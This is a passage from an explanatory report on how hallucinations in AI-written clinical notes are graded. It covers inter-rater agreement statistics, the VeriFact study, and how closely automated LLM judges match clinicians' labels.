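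Augnito's inference-tolerant instructions count the peptic ulcer diagnosis and the specialist referral as supported, yet such content can make a scribe a medical device in Australia. The Australian rule doesn't classify these inferences as errors. Software that only advises health professionals can be exempt from the register, though still regulated as a device, if it shows how it reached each recommendation and doesn't replace clinical judgement.

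### A separate label for inference

Evaluators can give inferences their own label instead of choosing between the two standards. In the rehabilitation audit, Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues used the label "deduction". Of the 1,190 phrases they graded, 71.3% had explicit support in the notes, 19.7% were deductions and 9.0% were hallucinations.

The error rate is 9.0% if deductions count as supported and 28.7% if they don't. The Augnito experiment showed a similar gap, but here only the treatment of one label changed. The table gives both rates for each way of writing the reports. GPT-5.2 wrote the generated reports using a single prompt, a separate prompt for each section, or separate prompts for extracting the facts and writing them up.

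| How the report was written | Reports | Phrases | Deductions | Hallucinations | Deductions and hallucinations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By clinicians | 2 | 297 | 11.1% | 22.6% | 33.7% |
| Single prompt | 3 | 252 | 21.8% | 6.3% | 28.2% |
| One prompt per section | 3 | 488 | 25.2% | 1.4% | 26.6% |
| Separate extraction and writing | 2 | 153 | 15.0% | 11.1% | 26.1% |

The choice of standard changes which AI method looks best, and so could change which product a buyer chooses. When deductions count as errors, the method that separates extraction from writing has the lowest error rate of the three, by a small margin. When deductions are accepted, it has the highest, at 11.1% compared with 1.4% for one prompt per section. However, two or three reports per method are far too few to rank the methods, and the study does not report how consistently graders distinguished deductions from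 hallucinations.

Abridge's five labels separate reasonable inferences from questionable ones, and the other three are directly supported, unmentioned and contradiction. An inference is reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would feel confident drawing it from the transcript alone. It is questionable if other interpretations are also plausible and most clinicians would not feel confident drawing it. By those definitions, the man's peptic ulcer is probably a questionable inference, since acid reflux, which the note also lists, could cause much the same pain.

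With the extra labels, graders have another boundary to disagree about. Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may differ over whether an inference is reasonable. Under its definitions, each grader also has to predict what most clinicians would think. A single grader can only guess at that, though a panel could vote on whether the inference is reasonable.

Outside medicine, people can separate explicit from implied statements fairly consistently. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, six of the researchers labelled 200 pairs of texts as explicit, implied, neutral or contradictory, with three judging each pair. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.71, and the majority matched the intended label 93.5% of the time. However, the texts described everyday situations, and the graders had discussed practice examples beforehand. Havaldar and colleagues caution that their data may not carry over to medical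 text.

Wrenn and colleagues propose scoring fabrication and valid inference separately in future studies. They also point out that an inference does less harm when the summary includes its evidence. If the summary calls a patient stable and gives the blood pressure, the receiving doctor has a basis for disagreeing. Notes could also include the evidence for a diagnosis. For example, "Possible peptic ulcer, given daily ibuprofen and burning pain after meals" keeps the inference and shows the evidence to both the grader and the doctor who must sign the note.

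## How often do clinicians agree on the labels?

Clinicians usually agree that a statement is supported, but they often disagree about which statements to reject. The best evidence comes from the VeriFact study, in which three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements. All three chose the same label for about two-thirds of them, and that label was usually Supported.

Other studies report agreement as a single coefficient, with published values ranging from 0.24 to 0.94. Much of that spread may come from differences in the statistic used and the statements graded.

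### Agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the share of statements to which two graders give the same label. Suppose two clinicians check the same 100 statements and call each one supported or negative:

| | Second clinician: supported | Second clinician: negative |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: supported | 88 | 5 |
| First clinician: negative | 5 | 2 |

The two clinicians agree on 90 of the 100 statements, so percent agreement is 90%. But both labeled 88 of those 90 supported, and two clinicians who labeled every statement supported without reading the chart would reach 100% agreement.

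Chance-corrected coefficients try to discount agreement of that kind. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have the form

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ only in how they estimate $p_e$.

For kappa, chance means that each grader hands out labels at random but at their own usual rates. If $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of statements to which the two graders give label $k$, then

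$$p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Each clinician in the example calls 93% of statements supported and 7% negative, so $p_e$ is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.870. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870), which is about 0.23.

AC1 treats lopsided labels as a sign that the graders seldom had to guess. With $q$ labels, and $\pi_k$ as the average share of label $k$ across the graders,

$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

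Here that comes to 0.130, and AC1 is about 0.89.

The two clinicians' agreement on the same 100 labels is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* gives a scale for AC1 on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". People often use the same words for kappa.

A hospital would probably want to know how often a second clinician would reject what the first one rejected. Specific agreement measures this directly, unlike either coefficient. The two clinicians gave 14 negative labels between them, and 4 of those (two statements, two labels each) had a match from the other clinician. Specific agreement is therefore 4/14, or about 0.29, on the negative label and 0.95 on the supported label.

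The next table compares the example with two others. In the middle column, each clinician still rejects seven statements but picks them at random. In the last column, percent agreement is again 90%, but each clinician rejects half of the statements.

| | Worked example | Seven rejected at random | Half rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
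| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Specific agreement, negative label | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

If the two clinicians in the worked example had each picked their seven rejections at random, AC1 would still be about 0.85, so a high AC1 on a mostly supported text is weak evidence that graders agree on the errors. Kappa would be close to zero for random picks, but it is unstable when few statements are rejected. If the clinicians had agreed on three of their seven rejections instead of two, kappa would have risen from 0.23 to 0.39.

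### Three clinicians per statement

Chung and colleagues report percent agreement and AC1 for the clinicians in the VeriFact study. They chose AC1 because label imbalance affects it less than it affects kappa. The percent agreement is an average over pairs of clinicians. Three clinicians make three pairs, so a statement scores 100% if all three labels match, 33% if only two match, and 0% if all three differ.

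The table shows percent agreement from the preprint, with AC1 in brackets. Each of the lower rows includes only the statements to which at least one clinician gave that row's label.

| Statements counted | Model-written, atomic claims | Model-written, sentences | Doctor-written, atomic claims | Doctor-written, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (13,290) | 88.5% (0.88) | 84.7% (0.83) | 73.3% (0.64) | 66.6% (0.52) |
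| At least one Supported (10,835) | 88.7% (0.88) | 84.9% (0.84) | 75.5% (0.71) | 65.8% (0.58) |
| At least one Not Supported (3,402) | 34.0% (0.09) | 31.4% (0.06) | 33.2% (0.02) | 32.1% (0.00) |
| At least one Not Addressed (3,979) | 31.1% (0.03) | 30.8% (0.02) | 45.7% (0.25) | 50.7% (0.34) |

Clinicians agree most on atomic claims from model-written summaries, most of which the chart plainly supports. They agree least on sentences from the doctors' own summaries. These sentences often had no basis in the stored notes, and some were fragments or instructions that the clinicians still had to label.

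Some disagreements probably came from how clinicians searched the notes rather than how they judged the evidence. A typical patient had 25 notes averaging 375 words each. A clinician who misses the only line that mentions a patient's lung disease will choose Not Addressed, while a colleague who finds it will choose Supported. In their description of the dataset, Chung and colleagues say that clinicians may differ in how they search, how they interpret what they find and how much evidence they require.

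The 25 clinicians came from fields as different as anaesthesiology, paediatrics and neurology, which may have lowered agreement. All of them were also co-authors on the study, so they may have understood the labels better than outside reviewers would.

The clinicians were unanimous on 8,842 statements (67%), split two to one on 3,970 (30%) and gave three different labels to 478 (4%). The first two figures can be worked out from the left-hand column, where the lower rows count a statement once for each different label it received. Those rows add up to 18,216, which is 4,926 more than the number of statements. Each three-way split adds two extra counts, or 956 in total, and the remaining 3,970 come from the two-to-one splits, which add one each.

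### Why agreement looks so low for the negative labels

The 31% to 34% agreement in the Not Supported row isn't comparable with the 88.5% in the top row, because it leaves out every statement that all three clinicians called Supported, and those make up most of the agreement in the top row. Nearly every remaining statement has at least one dissenting label, and a single dissent fixes the score at 33%. Three graders choosing between two labels would also score about 33% on this measure if each rejected 7% of statements at random.

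The selection also lowers AC1. Labels are fairly evenly mixed among the remaining statements, so the AC1 formula gives a chance agreement of 27% to 32%, and the observed agreement is barely higher.

Unanimous agreement is a better measure. The row's percentages and the 478 three-way splits imply that all three clinicians chose Not Supported for roughly 140 to 270 of the 3,402 statements, or 4% to 8%. If they had assigned the label at random, with the same number of statements receiving it from at least one clinician, all three would have chosen it about 0.3% of the time. The clinicians therefore shared some understanding of the label, but one clinician's choice of Not Supported was a poor predictor of what the other two would choose.

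Clinicians agreed more often on Not Addressed when they labeled the doctors' summaries. Agreement was 45.7% for claims and 50.7% for sentences. A statement that split the clinicians can't score above 33%, so they must have been unanimous on at least 19% of the claims and 26% of the sentences. The higher agreement makes sense because the doctors' summaries contained many statements that the record clearly didn't address. The model's summaries contained few, and agreement on the label there was about 31%.

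Disagreement over which negative label to use, such as when an allergy list may or may not be complete, explains only some of the disputes. The clinicians disagreed on 4,448 statements, and only 2,455 statements received no vote for Supported. Even if all 2,455 were disputed, at least 1,993 disputed statements, about 45% of the total, had both a vote for Supported and a vote against it. Merging Not Supported with Not Addressed would not resolve those disagreements. Partly correct statements and debatable inferences could both cause them.

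The preprint doesn't report specific agreement for each label, and its table doesn't give enough information to calculate it. For Not Supported, the figure could be from about 0.1 to 0.5, depending on how many split statements had two votes for that label and how many had one. The released dataset includes each clinician's labels, so a researcher with access could calculate the agreement.

### Judging errors that someone has already flagged

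Graders tend to agree less when they see only suspected errors, because the easy statements have been removed. In *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?*, a preprint posted by Bergman, Liu and colleagues in August 2026, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Fox and colleagues reported that the clinicians' agreement (AC1) was 0.24 and concluded that there was no human consensus to use as the truth.

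The share of errors the clinicians accepted determines how poor an AC1 of 0.24 is. If they accepted half, any two of them agreed about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they had flipped coins. If they accepted only a third, 0.24 is close to what they would have scored by accepting a third at random. AC1 has the same weakness in the worked example, so readers need the share accepted as well as the coefficient.

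Two clinicians reviewed proposed errors for Fox and colleagues, one a physician author of the study and the other independent. Between them they reviewed 46 errors and rejected one, although the study's AI reviewers had already rejected 13 of the 46. The clinicians reviewed different errors, so their rate of agreement cannot be calculated. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may simply have accepted whatever they were shown.

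### One question about the whole note

Some studies ask reviewers about a whole note instead of each statement. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used recordings of 97 outpatient visits. For each visit, they compared a note from Suki's AI scribe with one a physician wrote from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers, who didn't know which was which, rated each note from 1 to 5 on ten qualities and answered yes or no to the question "Are any inaccuracies due to hallucinated content?"

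The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Palm and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.94 on this question and call it high. The score is a statistic called $r_{WG}$, which is neither kappa nor AC1:

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the reviewers' answers about one note, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance expected if answers were spread evenly over the options. $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 for a yes-or-no question and 2 for the 1-to-5 scale used for the other ten questions.

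It's unclear from the paper which value was used to calculate the 0.94. The reviewers would have agreed on at least 94% of notes if it was 0.25, but only about 76% if it was 2. Two reviewers who answered "yes" at random, at the rates reported for the two kinds of note, would agree about 63% of the time, so 76% would be much less reassuring than 94%.

Reviewers could agree perfectly on this question without having found the same errors. If one noticed an invented age and the other an invented fever, both would answer "yes" and count as agreeing. The list of criteria also doesn't define "hallucinated", so each reviewer had to decide what the word covered.

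All of the paper's authors disclosed commercial ties to Suki. *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, a Suki whitepaper by Gupta, is much less positive about this kind of review. Suki ran the PDQI-9, the note-quality questionnaire from which Palm and colleagues adapted theirs, on 84 paired notes and found that raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination. Suki's announcement of the whitepaper gives no coefficients to compare with the 0.94. An older study of emergency department notes, cited by Fox and colleagues, also found the questionnaire unreliable. Two people rated each of 220 notes, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.07.

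Raters can also differ in how strict they are. Palm and colleagues found that one of their two cardiology reviewers was a "hard grader" who consistently gave lower scores than the other reviewers. They argue that averaging the two reviewers' scores makes this harmless when comparing two notes from the same visit, since the strict reviewer marks both down. The difference in strictness would still matter a great deal to a hospital that wanted to know the actual error rate.

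### What a majority vote hides

Evaluators usually need one final label per statement to score a summary or test an automated judge. Chung and colleagues used the majority label, which they describe as the judgement of an average clinician. This label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or split two to one, as it was for 30% of the labels in the study.

A label decided by a narrow vote can easily change with the panel. Suppose 60% of all clinicians would accept the peptic ulcer diagnosis in the note about the man with stomach pain, and the rest would reject it. The majority of a randomly chosen panel of three would accept it 65% of the time and reject it 35% of the time. The final label would depend on which clinicians were chosen, but readers who saw only the label couldn't tell that it was less settled than the one on his penicillin allergy.

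Majority voting can also lower the measured error rate. If three graders each rejected 7% of statements, but never the same ones, the error rate by majority vote would be zero. That would be correct if the rejections were careless mistakes, but if each grader had caught real errors that the other two missed, none of those errors would be counted.

The vote split three ways on 478 statements, with one vote for Supported and one for each of the two negative labels. Because no label had a majority, these statements went to further clinicians and, if necessary, to a discussion. The new clinicians could still decide that the chart supported the statement. If the two negative labels had been combined into one, all 478 statements would have been negative by two votes to one, with no discussion.

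Discussion has an advantage over voting because a clinician who found the relevant line in the record can show it to one who didn't. But discussion ends only when everyone agrees, and people may give way to a confident or senior colleague. The consensus label doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind because of the evidence.

### Disagreement that doesn't go away

Majority votes make sense if there is one right label and each grader sometimes misses it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) challenged that assumption for ordinary language in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, which studied sentence pairs of the kind used in natural language inference. Disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context people saw. They concluded that much of the disagreement was not noise, and argued that researchers should test whether models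 can predict the whole distribution of human judgements instead of a single label.

Even a hundred clinicians might never agree on some medical statements. They might disagree about whether a patient who reports only a penicillin allergy has denied a sulfonamide allergy, or whether burning pain and daily ibuprofen are enough to record an ulcer. If 60 of them accept the ulcer, "60% would accept this" is a more accurate result than "supported", and the doctor signing the note can see that colleagues may read it differently.

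Reporting the share of clinicians who chose each label works less well for checking a long chart, where a grader can be wrong because they missed something. Suppose one clinician finds the note that records a patient's lung disease and two overlook it. The chart supports the statement that the patient has lung disease, and reporting that only one in three clinicians thought so would preserve the mistake. An evaluator could show each grader the passages the others relied on and ask for a second label. This should resolve disagreements caused by missed passages, leaving those caused by differences of interpretation.

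Estimating how clinicians' labels are distributed also takes more than three labels per statement. A two-to-one split could easily come from a statement that 90% of clinicians would accept or from one that divides them evenly. Collecting three labels per statement already took a long time in the VeriFact study, so collecting dozens would be practical only for a small sample, such as the statements on which the first three graders disagreed.

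## How closely do automated judges match clinicians?

In favourable tests, where a model wrote the text from the same notes the judge checks, automated judges match clinicians' labels on about nine statements in ten. On text that doctors wrote, VeriFact's judge matches about two labels in three. Neither figure means much unless we know how often a clinician would match the same labels.

### VeriFact and the final labels

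In the preprint by Chung and colleagues, VeriFact's best settings matched the clinicians' final labels on 88.8% of the atomic claims and 92.7% of the sentences in model-written summaries. HLTH's news item *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports 93.2% for the version in *NEJM AI*, but doesn't specify whether that figure is for claims or sentences.

The preprint's figures are slightly too high because Chung and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings and reported the best result on the same statements they had used to compare them. Some of the best combination's lead could be luck. The effect is probably small, since the leading combinations scored almost the same, but it would be better to choose the settings using data from some patients and report the results for others.

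VeriFact's main error is that it labels claims Not Supported when clinicians label them Not Addressed. One of the best combinations never labeled a sentence from a model-written summary Not Addressed. This may be partly because the search gives the judge up to 50 facts about the patient. A few of them will usually be on the same topic as the claim, so the claim will seldom look unaddressed.

This fault matters most for the doctors' summaries, which contain many statements that the stored notes don't address. Merging the two negative labels raises agreement on these summaries from about two-thirds to 79.2% for claims and 78.5% for sentences. Even on the simpler question of whether the chart supports a statement, VeriFact and the clinicians still disagreed about one time in five.

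A generated summary that a doctor has edited falls somewhere between generated and doctor-written text. The doctor may add things that no earlier note records, such as a conversation at the bedside. Chung and colleagues expect agreement on claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% as doctors add more of this material.

### Is VeriFact better than the average clinician?

The preprint's abstract suggests that VeriFact "exceeds the average clinician's ability" to check text against a chart. But it compares VeriFact's score for sentences, 92.7%, with the highest agreement between clinicians for claims, 88.5%. The clinicians' figure for sentences was 84.7%, which puts VeriFact 8 points ahead. For claims, VeriFact scored 88.8%, practically the same as the clinicians.

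More importantly, the two percentages measure different things. The clinicians' figure compares one clinician with another, so a mistake by either lowers it. VeriFact's figure compares the judge with a majority label, and the vote removes many individual mistakes. Suppose two clinicians each mislabel 6 of 100 statements, but never the same ones. They agree on only 88, although each labels 94 correctly.

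A simple model estimates how often a clinician is right from how often two clinicians agree. Assume there are two labels, every clinician is right with the same probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement $p$ is

$$p = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

and therefore

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2p - 1}}{2}$$

Clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims, which implies that each is right about 94% of the time. They agreed on 84.7% of sentences, which implies about 92%. By this estimate, VeriFact did worse than the average clinician on claims (88.8% against 94%) and about as well on sentences (92.7% against 92%).

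This model is crude, because VeriFact uses three labels and clinicians reading the same chart will sometimes make the same mistake. The votes give a range without relying on the model. When three clinicians split two to one, one disagrees with the final label, and two of the three pairs disagree with each other. When all three choose different labels, two disagree with the final label, and all three pairs disagree. Individual clinicians therefore disagree with the final label between half and two-thirds as often as pairs of clinicians disagree with each other.

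| | Model-written, atomic claims | Model-written, sentences | Doctor-written, atomic claims | Doctor-written, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician with another | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| One clinician with the final label | 92–94% | 90–92% | 82–87% | 78–83% |
| VeriFact with the final label | 88.8% | 92.7% | 64.9% | 66.8% |

VeriFact beat the average clinician only on sentences from model-written summaries, and by no more than about three percentage points. It did worse than the average clinician on claims from those summaries. On doctor-written summaries, it trailed by at least 17 points on claims and about 11 on sentences.

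The middle row slightly favors the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote helped decide the final label. A fair comparison would leave that vote out and score the clinician and the judge against the same remaining labels. With three clinicians per statement, the two who remain sometimes disagree, so one option is to use only the statements on which they agree. On such claims from model-written summaries, the third clinician gave the same label at least 93% of the time, so a judge would have to beat 93% on those claims to do better than a clinician. These claims are easier than average, so VeriFact's 88.8% on all claims can't be compared with that figure.

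The dataset that Chung and colleagues released in 2026 includes both VeriFact's labels and the clinicians', so researchers with access to it could make the comparison. They would need to report the results separately for each label, because most statements in the model-written summaries are supported.

### A panel large enough to leave one physician out

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of seven physicians, enough to compare automated judges with clinicians. For each of 30 hospital patients, senior physicians chose three facts that a discharge summary must not omit, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. The panel then read 60 generated summaries, two per patient, and recorded whether each contained the three facts chosen for that patient. A jury of ten language models answered the same questions by majority vote.

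On summaries that GPT-4o had helped write, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81. Each physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67. The 95% interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to 0.29, so the study shows that the jury was not much worse than a single physician, but not that it was better. On summaries from a second model, DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 0.75, nearly the same as the physicians'.

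The jury matched the panel more closely than any one of the jury's ten members did, just as a majority of physicians is more reliable than one physician. A hospital that runs a single judge shouldn't expect agreement this close.

The task was also easier than VeriFact's, because each question was whether a short summary contained one given fact, and there was no long chart to search. The jury also checked the summaries for contradictions with the key facts, but the seven physicians labelled only whether each fact was present, so the kappas don't measure how well the jury detected contradictions.

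### Why the results vary so much

Two more studies show how widely agreement between automated judges and clinicians varies. Dua and colleagues had clinicians review some of the decisions behind FairSumEval, their method for checking discharge summaries against the notes. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on summaries of Russian-language patient records. The summaries were written to help radiologists interpret abdominal scans.

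| Study | What the judge reads | What it labels | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Up to 50 facts found by a search | Each claim or sentence, three labels | Final label from at least three clinicians | 65% to 93% agreement |
| Grolleau and colleagues | A summary and a named fact | Whether the fact is present | Majority of seven physicians | Kappa 0.75 to 0.81 |
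| Dua and colleagues, clinician check | The notes given to the summarising model | Each fact, supported or not | One clinician per fact | 19 of 20 |
| Dua and colleagues, larger audit | The same notes | The same two labels | Another language model | 88.0% agreement |
| Borisov and colleagues | A record and its summary | Whether the summary contains a hallucination | Consensus of three radiologists | Kendall's W 0.37 to 0.55 |

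Much of the difference comes from how the judge gets its evidence. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used for answers based on practice guidelines was given only the question, one claim and the quotations attached to it, so it couldn't miss a relevant line elsewhere. VeriFact's judge depends on what the search finds, and its third label adds another way to disagree with clinicians.

The FairSumEval study's result of 19 out of 20 is encouraging but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 76% to 99%. Five clinicians checked four facts each, and each clinician reviewed a different patient, so the study can't show how often two clinicians would have agreed.

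The 88.0% agreement in the larger audit is between two language models, not between a model and clinicians. Claude Opus 4.6 checked GPT-OSS 120B's labels by judging the same items without seeing those labels.

The audit also shows that two judges can agree on 88% of a balanced sample and still give quite different support rates for a whole set of summaries. Dua and colleagues drew about equal numbers of facts that GPT-OSS had labelled supported and unsupported. Claude's labels differed for 10.1% of the supported facts and 14.0% of the unsupported ones. In the physicians' own summaries, however, GPT-OSS labelled only 18.8% of the facts as supported. If Claude's labels differed at the same rates there, it would label about 28% as supported.

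Borisov and colleagues found the weakest match. They asked six fairly small open-weight models whether each of 180 summaries contained information that was missing from the record or misrepresented it. Groups of three radiologists answered the same question by consensus. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters rank the same items, was between 0.37 and 0.55, and more detailed instructions didn't consistently raise it. W isn't comparable with kappa, because a W of 0.5 between two raters means their rankings are unrelated. Most of these results therefore show agreement no better than chance. The W values may be somewhat too low, because yes-or-no answers produce many tied ranks, which reduce W unless the calculation corrects for them.

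The radiologists' own hallucination scores are also puzzling. On the published scale, 1 means a summary contains a hallucination and 0 means it doesn't. Each of the six models that wrote the summaries averaged between 0.60 and 0.90. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average, yet the radiologists rated its summaries best for relevance and structure. The model may really have hallucinated most often, or the scale used in practice may have been the reverse of the published one. If the radiologists and the judges used the scale in opposite directions, W would understate how well the judges performed.

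The examples in the paper are easier to interpret:

- A summary said that a patient abused alcohol. The record mentioned heavy smoking but not alcohol abuse, and the judge found nothing wrong.
- A summary described a chest X-ray from 4 April 2025. The record contained that X-ray, but the judge said it didn't.
- A summary gave a diagnosis of non-small-cell lung cancer. The judge called this unconfirmed because the record gave the diagnosis code for a cancer of the lower lobe, bronchi or lung. But the record also said squamous cell carcinoma, which is a type of non-small-cell lung cancer.
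- A summary said that a patient had been admitted with a cough and fever, when the actual complaints were abdominal pain and nausea. The judge caught this error.

The first two are clear mistakes by the judge. The third depends on the grading standard, since a literal grader might require the record's own term. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such judges to look for hallucinations. Their evidence supports that advice for small models that give one verdict on a whole summary, but it is less informative about larger models that check one claim at a time.

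Automated judges have produced some of their best-looking results when scoring overall quality. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare, describes one whose scores on a nine-part questionnaire closely matched clinicians' scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82. It took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. The questionnaire covers thoroughness and organisation as well as accuracy, so a judge could match the clinicians' scores without finding the same false statements.

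### Added text and missing text

Researchers can also test a judge without clinicians' labels by planting errors in notes that are otherwise correct. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this for notes of recorded consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They had first considered using the clinician-written notes in two public collections as the correct answers, but all 98 of the notes they audited against the transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. Grading a judge against such notes would penalize it for correct decisions.

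They instead listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the note to match. They then made flawed copies with one error each. In 202 copies they added or altered a fact, and in 293 they removed one. They tested eight versions of a judge, which differed in three ways:

- The judge checked faithfulness alone, or completeness as well.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers asked it once, or eight times and combined the answers.

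The main measure is how often the judge scored the flawed copy below the correct note, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. The judge can search the transcript for a fever added to the note about the man with stomach pain, but if his penicillin allergy is deleted, nothing in the note prompts a search for it.

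These scores overstate what a judge can do in a hospital, where nobody has a correct copy for comparison. On single notes, the simplest judge, which checked only faithfulness, flagged 9.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 8.9% of the correct ones. When the same judge was also told to check completeness, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8% respectively, so most of the increase would have happened even if nothing was missing.

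Errors in what a note says can also be hard to find without a correct copy. Fox and colleagues ran one of the best versions of their judge on 300 medical texts from MEDEC, a collection whose errors physicians had labelled. When the judge could compare an incorrect text with its corrected version, it scored 0.83. When it saw one text at a time and was allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones, it found 51% of the errors. These texts came without a source record, so the judge had to rely on medical knowledge. It might do better with a transcript to check against.

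The gap between added and missing content appeared in two families of models. The main tests used a GPT model, with reasoning turned off to keep costs down. When the researchers repeated two of the eight versions with a Gemini model, the scores were 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered facts, and 0.55 and 0.68 for missing ones. The better of these two versions found about a fifth of the notes with missing facts while flagging less than 4% of the correct ones. The Gemini model couldn't run without reasoning, so either the model or the extra reasoning could explain the improvement over the GPT model.

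Fox works at Composo, a company that runs automated judges. The study also tested the company's own faithfulness judge, which did no better, with 0.89 for added or altered facts and 0.52 for missing ones.

The jury in the discharge-summary study did well at finding whether facts were missing, with a kappa of 0.81, because physicians had already named the facts and the judges could look up each one. Fox and colleagues improved detection in the same way, using a system that listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one. It still flagged only 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact, along with 2.7% of the correct notes.

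Missing facts can affect how well a judge assesses the statements that remain. Suppose the note about the man with stomach pain says he takes 400 mg of ibuprofen but leaves out the doctor's instruction to stop. The transcript supports the dose, so a judge that checks one statement at a time will pass it, but the next doctor could easily conclude that he should still be taking the drug.

Clinicians may not share this weakness, but they still miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients with planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Reviewing messages is a different task from checking notes, so the comparison is rough.

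### When the same model writes and judges

In the VeriFact preprint, the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split both the summaries and the charts into claims, and judged the results. Chung and colleagues gave it different instructions for each task, but it may still misread the same phrase in every task.

Suppose a note says that a patient has "MS", meaning mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The model misreads this as multiple sclerosis when it writes the summary, and makes the same mistake when it splits the chart into a database of facts. The judge then labels the summary's claim Supported because it matches the database. A clinician who read the original note would probably notice the error.

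The clinicians in the VeriFact study read the original notes, so any shared errors of this kind have already lowered the 88.8% figure, though it doesn't show how many there were. A hospital that used the system every day would have no clinicians' labels to compare its output with, so it wouldn't see these errors.

The 2026 dataset makes it possible to look for errors shared by a judge and the model that wrote the summary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote all the generated summaries, and the dataset includes labels from judges based on Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. Researchers could check whether the Llama judges accepted more of the statements that clinicians had rejected than the Gemma and Qwen judges did. If the difference appeared in the Llama-written summaries but not in the doctors' summaries, shared errors would be a likely explanation. The DeepSeek judges would be less useful for this comparison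 because they are also built on Llama.

Asking the same judge several times does little to correct its errors. In the study of planted errors, combining eight answers raised the scores for missing facts by only 0.01 to 0.05. Dua and colleagues ran FairSumEval three times with different random seeds, and the share of supported facts varied by half a percentage point or less. That shows the method is stable, but stable results can still be wrong, for example if the judge misreads "MS" the same way every time.

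Using several models works better if they make different mistakes. The jury of ten did better than any of its members, so at least some of their errors must have been different. But models trained on much the same text may misread some of the same phrases and agree on the wrong label. Evaluators would miss these errors if they reviewed only the statements on which the models disagree, so they would also need clinicians to check a sample of the statements that every model accepted.

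## Which changes to a grading guide make graders agree more?

Merging "unsupported" and "contradicted" into one label gives the largest measured rise in agreement, but much of that rise occurs because graders have fewer labels to disagree about. Describing every score in detail improves agreement for some automated judges and reduces it for others. Training graders and giving them a shared checklist both make sense, but how much each helps is less clear.

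### Merging the negative labels

Chung and colleagues also scored VeriFact after combining its two negative labels, Not Supported and Not Addressed, into one. The table shows how often VeriFact matched the clinicians' final label before and after this change, with AC1, the chance-corrected coefficient, in brackets. Each row uses the search settings that worked best with three labels.

| Text and unit | Three labels | Two labels | Gain in points |
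|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, atomic claims | 88.8% (0.88) | 89.3% (0.88) | 0.5 |
| Model-written, sentences | 92.7% (0.92) | 92.8% (0.92) | 0.1 |
| Doctor-written, atomic claims | 64.9% (0.53) | 79.0% (0.61) | 14.1 |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.8% (0.53) | 77.9% (0.57) | 11.1 |

Other settings gave slightly higher two-label figures for the doctors' text, 79.2% for claims and 78.5% for sentences.

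Merging labels can never lower percent agreement, because graders who chose the same label before the merger still match afterwards. Merging Not Supported and Not Addressed raises agreement by the share of statements that both sides rejected under different labels. That was 14.1% of the doctors' claims, or about 40% of the disagreements between VeriFact and the clinicians on those claims. The merger did not resolve the other 60%, where one side accepted the claim and the other rejected it.

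Merging two labels into one raises agreement even between graders who guess. If two people each pick one of three labels at random, they match one time in three. If two of those labels are then counted as one, the two people match five times in nine, or 56%. Cohen's kappa correctly stays at zero, but AC1 rises from 0 to 0.20. Part of VeriFact's rise in AC1 on the doctors' text could come from this effect.

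AC1 can also fall while percent agreement rises, so someone who saw only the percentages would think the labels had become more reliable. With one of the weakest searches, which gave the judge only five facts from the current admission, the merger raised agreement on model-written claims from 60.6% to 62.0% but lowered AC1 from 0.52 to 0.41. These figures imply that chance agreement doubled, from about 18% to 36%, while the merger removed disagreements on only 1.4% of the claims.

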